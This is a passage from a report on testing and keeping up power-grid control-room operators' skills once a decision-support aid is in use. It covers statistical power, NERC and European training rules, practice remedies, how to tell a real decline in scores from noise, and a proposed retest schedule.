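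Twenty operators are necessary because the failures are so few. With only ten failure cases in each condition, a difference between 3 and 6 correct could easily be chance (p = 0.37). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%, the company needs about 42 independent decisions in each condition. Twenty operators with four failure cases each provide 80, but decisions by the same person resemble each other. If they correlate at 0.3, the 80 are worth about

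80 / [1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3] = 42

This is a cautious estimate, since each operator also serves as their own comparison. Even so, the test would probably miss a smaller decline, say from 60% to 50%, so a company shouldn't treat a nonsignificant result as proof of safety.

Many control rooms have fewer than 20 operators, but companies with similar networks could run the same cases and pool the results, as the Australian distribution companies did with EXPERTise. A company on its own can still run the protocol with eight people, but should describe it as a test for gross faults.

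Before the first session, the company should write down which results would stop it from buying the aid. A reasonable rule is to buy it only if operators using the aid take no forbidden action they would have avoided without it, and solve at least as many of the failure cases as they would without it. The aid in the invented example would fail the second condition despite its score of 91. The designers could then add a warning or ask operators for a diagnosis first, and repeat the test with new cases.

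## Keeping operators' skills and checking them over time

An operator who does well with a new aid in a test before purchase still has the skills they built up without it, so the test can't show how well they will perform three years later, or how well an apprentice who has always had the aid will perform. Once the aid is in use, a company has to give operators regular practice without it and check whether the practice is enough. Regulators already require some training and testing, but not of this kind.

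### What the rules require

Most operators in North American transmission control rooms need a certificate from NERC, which they earn by passing a multiple-choice exam on running the grid and on NERC's standards. The certificate lasts three years, according to the training company HSI's *NERC Certification Exam*, and operators renew it by collecting hours of continuing education. At least 30 hours must cover NERC's standards, and at least 30 must involve simulation or emergency response. Simulator sessions earn credit, but so do tabletop exercises, in which people only talk through an event.

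The exam tests what operators know when they qualify, and their training hours show what training they have attended since. Neither shows whether an operator can still find a difficult fault. PJM has its own training and certification requirements and lets operators keep a credential by retesting (PJM, 2026). Retesting is closer to a check on skill, but it is optional.

Companies must also train their operators. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* requires each company to list the real-time tasks that affect reliability on its own network, review the list every year and train operators in those tasks. The company must verify "at least once" that each operator can do each assigned task, and a supervisor's dated check sheet is enough evidence. If a task is new or has changed, the company has six months to verify that operators can do it.

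The six-month rule is the most useful one for a company that introduces a decision aid. The standard doesn't mention such aids, so the company has to judge whether an aid changes a task. Software that proposes the switching operators used to work out themselves surely does. But the company could meet the rule by checking only that operators can do the task with the aid.

The company could go further by adding a separate task to its list, such as "relieve an overloaded line with the recommendation tool unavailable". It would then have to verify within six months that every operator can do this without the tool. Compliance staff may object, because each added task is another on which an auditor could find a missed verification. One or two such tasks seem worth that risk.

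NERC requires simulator training only at companies responsible for certain limits that operators must respect to prevent a cascading failure. It sets no minimum number of hours. An earlier version of its training standard required 32 hours of emergency training a year, and some course descriptions, such as the one for 360training's *Bulk Electric System Restoration II*, still include that figure.

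Two further standards cover restoration after a blackout. NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* requires transmission companies to train their operators in restoration every year. The training covers priorities, reconnecting separate parts of the network, and building "cranking paths", the routes that carry power from plants that can start by themselves to plants that can't. Under NERC's *System Restoration Coordination*, the organisation that oversees reliability in a region must run two restoration drills a year and invite each transmission company in its plan at least once every two calendar years. The company must take part when invited, but an operator who is on leave could miss the drill.

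None of these rules requires operators to show that they can work without a decision aid. The rules also mostly don't cover distribution control rooms, so a distribution company has to write its own rules.

European rules leave certification to each transmission company. Operators may not work unsupervised until they have completed the company's training programme and a company representative has certified them. *Operational Security*, the relevant part of the regulation as kept by the UK after it left the European Union, also requires continuous training, including in how to recognise and respond to exceptional situations. The company decides whether the loss of an aid counts as one. A company can test its operators on their own network, which a common exam can't do, but it is also judging its own staff and may be short of people to fill shifts.

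### Five ways to keep skills in use

| Remedy | What operators practise | Main cost | Risk on the live network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator drills with the aid off | Hard faults, emergency switching orders, bad data | Simulator, trainers and cover for shifts | None |
| Scheduled manual operation | Everyday diagnosis and balancing | Slower or more expensive decisions | Real, but a company can limit it |
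| Restoration exercises | Rebuilding the network with other control rooms | Staff time at many organisations at once | Someone may mistake a drill message for a real order |
| Time with field crews | Questioning crews and judging their reports | Days away from the desk | Almost none |
| Jobs that keep non-routine work | Depends on the work | Some of the labour the aid was meant to save | Small if the work is offline |

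The evidence for all five remedies is indirect. It comes from other occupations or from studies that measured something else. None of it comes from trials comparing grid operators who received a remedy with those who didn't.

The case for simulator drills is probably the strongest, because they are the only safe way to practise faults that are both rare and dangerous. In the study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted fine control better than total experience did, which suggests that skills need continued practice. Greitzer and Podmore report that other industries have successfully used recognition-primed decision making to train airline crews and nuclear plant teams, but their own work on a grid scenario didn't test whether operators kept a skill for longer.

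Trainers should vary how the aid fails in drills. If it is off from the start, operators practise the whole diagnosis. If it stops halfway through, they practise taking over an event they haven't followed closely, which Bainbridge thought especially hard. In some drills the aid should stay on and give wrong output, because an operator who relies on it too much may still do well when it is off.

**Scheduled manual operation** gives operators far more practice than a simulator can. At Green Mountain Power, each operator handled roughly 70 outages a month. Diagnosing one in ten without an aid would give each operator about seven practice cases a month and take no simulator time. But some customers would wait longer for power. If working by hand adds five minutes to an outage that affects 600 people, the outage grows by 50 customer-hours.

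The aid can keep running where the operator can't see it, with a colleague watching it and ready to step in. Protection relays and any software that blocks switching onto a line where a crew is working should stay on. The company should cancel manual periods when a storm is coming or equipment is out of service. Cancelling them makes the practice safer but easier, since operators will mostly see routine faults on quiet days. Manual operation can therefore keep everyday skills fresh, but it can't replace drills on difficult faults.

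**Restoration exercises** are already compulsory for many companies, so the extra cost of making them more useful may be small. PJM's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) list a restoration drill and a summer emergency drill in May and a grid security drill in November. PolicyRisk's *FERC Seeks Comments on Grid Emergency Data Rules* gives the US regulator's estimate that paperwork for the standard on restoring the system takes 30,576 hours and costs about $1.9 million a year. The estimate does not cover the drills.

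These exercises are operators' best chance to practise with other control rooms, but they are a poor test of individuals because dozens of people take part and an operator may spend much of the day waiting for someone else to energise a line. A company could improve the exercise by taking away its restoration software for an hour and having each operator plan at least one step before hearing the team's plan.

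**Time with field crews** should help distribution operators most, because the Vermont interviews found that these operators rely on crews to work out what has happened. An operator who has stood under a damaged line knows what a crew can and can't see from the road, and may ask better questions on the phone. The interviews show that getting information from crews is an important skill, but not that visits maintain it. For transmission operators, a shift in a neighbouring control room may be more useful, because many of the calls on the day of the 2003 blackout were between control rooms.

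Wiggins and colleagues favour **keeping non-routine work in the job**, along with regular formal training. They base this on a link between job excitement and test scores, though either could cause the other. They also suggest recruiting people who find technical work exciting, but that won't help for long if the work becomes dull. A better approach is to give operators some of the difficult work that surrounds the aid, such as preparing emergency switching plans, investigating the aid's mistakes and writing scenarios for colleagues. This takes paid time, which a company may not have if it has already cut staff because of the aid.

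If a company can afford only two of these, it should choose simulator drills for hard faults and regular unaided diagnosis for ordinary ones. The least expensive way to practice unaided diagnosis is to ask operators for their own diagnosis before showing them the aid's answer, which requires no special shifts.

### Telling a real decline from noise

An operator's score can fall because they have lost skill, or because they slept badly, made fewer lucky guesses or got harder cases. To distinguish lost skill from the other causes, a company needs to know how much scores vary when skill stays the same.

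Test-retest reliability, r, is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. If nobody's skill changes in between, the typical error in one score is SD × √(1 − r), where SD is the standard deviation of scores across operators. A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the typical error in a change is √2 times as large. About 95% of changes caused by error alone fall within 1.96 times that amount:

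smallest reliable change = 1.96 × SD × √(2(1 − r))

For the mean of n operators, the company divides this by √n, because individual errors partly cancel out.

| Reliability | One operator | Mean of 20 operators |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.75 | 1.4 SD | 0.31 SD |
| r = 0.46 | 2.0 SD | 0.46 SD |

The second row uses roughly the correlation that the one-year retest of transmission operators implies. Suppose a team averages 50 on an unaided test, with a standard deviation of 10, and Operator J drops from 55 to 43. That 12-point fall is within the range of error in both rows. With r = 0.46, J's score would have to fall by about 20 points before the company could be confident of a real change. A 5-point fall in the mean of all 20 operators, however, would be more than error alone is likely to produce.

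The true threshold may be lower than the second row suggests. Some operators improve over a year and others get worse, which lowers the correlation even if the test is accurate. Treating these changes as error sets the threshold too high. The estimate is also rough because it comes from only 21 people, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.03 to 0.74. A company should measure reliability by testing operators twice within two or three weeks, when their skill has had little time to change, and preferably pool its results with other companies.

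Two other effects can make individual results misleading. Even if nobody's skill changed, a company that tested 20 operators would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one operator's score fall beyond the threshold (1 − 0.975²⁰). People with very high scores have also usually had some good luck, so they tend to score lower next time. With r = 0.46, we would expect an operator in J's team who scored 65 to score about 57 a year later without losing any skill. A manager who looked for the biggest falls would therefore often pick out the best operators.

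These tests are therefore better for tracking groups than for judging individuals. A group average can still miss individual declines, since three operators could get much worse while the others improved enough to offset them. To measure one person more precisely, the company can test them twice on each occasion and average the scores. If r is 0.75 for a single test, this raises it to about 0.86 and lowers the threshold from 1.4 to about 1.05 standard deviations.

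The company should also standardize each year's results with the first year's average and standard deviation, so that a decline across the whole control room stays visible.

### Practice effects, fairness and fear of grading

People often do better on a test the second time because they know what to expect. If operators' skill falls by 0.5 standard deviations but familiarity with the test adds 0.3, their scores will fall by only 0.2, and the company may conclude that there is no problem. A practice session before the first scored test removes some of this effect. The company also needs several versions of the test with different grid faults, and should give half the operators version A first and the other half version B. Otherwise, an easier second version will make operators appear to have improved.

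A control room that doesn't yet have the aid makes a useful comparison. If its operators' scores rise by 0.3 while those of operators with the aid stay level, the aid's users may be less skilled than they would have been without it.

A test's fairness depends partly on when operators take it and how it is scored. Operators tested at the end of a night shift are at a disadvantage compared with rested colleagues, as are those who have just moved from another region. Tests that reward speed may penalise people who check their answers. Operators should be able to see their results and challenge the scoring.

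Operators who fear the results of skill tests have reason to study for the test instead of learning the job. They also have reason to avoid practising by hand where others can see their mistakes, as some pilots reportedly do. One remedy is to separate practice from assessment. Trainers would see individual practice scores, managers would see only group averages, and nobody would use the scores to decide pay or promotion.

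A company can't promise operators that their simulator results will stay completely secret. If an operator re-energises a line in the simulator while a crew is still working on it, the trainer has to act, and operators should know this before they agree to take part. Auditors can also ask for evidence that a company has verified its operators' capabilities, and NERC suggests records with each employee's name and the date as evidence. If a company uses its retest for this, it may have to show individual results to an auditor. It is simpler to have a separate pass-or-fail check for compliance and keep the detailed scores for training.

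### A proposed retest schedule

The schedule below is a proposal for a control room with about 20 operators. No regulator requires it, and the intervals are based on judgement because the evidence doesn't show how quickly grid operators lose skills.

| When | Test | What should trigger action |
|---|---|---|
| Before the aid goes live | Two versions of about ten short unaided cases, two or three weeks apart | Any forbidden action: the operator trains and passes a new case before using the aid |
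| Within six months of going live | Pass-or-fail check on each task the aid has changed, with the aid off | A fail: the operator works under supervision on that task until they pass |
| Every six months | A new version of the short cases, unaided | Group mean down by 0.3 SD: more practice for everyone. Down by 0.46 SD: review how much the aid does |
| Every year | Long simulator scenarios in which the aid stops or gives wrong advice | Operators solve fewer of these cases than they did at first: change the aid's warnings or ask for a diagnosis first |
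| After a major software update or more than three months' absence | A few unaided cases and a few with the aid wrong | Any forbidden action, or repeated acceptance of wrong advice: retrain before unsupervised work |
| Before a new operator first uses the aid | The same unaided cases as everyone else | Below the agreed pass mark: continue training without the aid |

The six-monthly cases take little time. Each operator needs 50 minutes to complete ten five-minute cases, so testing 20 operators twice a year takes about 33 hours of their time, plus the work of writing and scoring new versions.

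The lower trigger of 0.3 standard deviations will sometimes cause false alarms. This is acceptable because extra practice does little harm, whereas waiting for certainty could leave operators with weakened skills in charge for another six months. Changing the aid is more disruptive, so it needs stronger evidence.

If an individual operator's score falls by more than 1.4 standard deviations, the operator should take another version of the test within a month. If the second score is also low, the trainer should look at which cases went wrong and arrange practice on those. A forbidden action calls for a response the first time, regardless of the operator's scores, because it breaks a safety rule.

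If the group's scores fall, the company should look at the score for each skill before choosing a remedy. Operators who have become slower at everyday diagnosis may need more manual shifts, while those who miss bad data need simulator cases with faulty readings. If scores haven't recovered after another six months, more practice of the same kind probably won't be enough, and the company should give part of the decision back to its operators.
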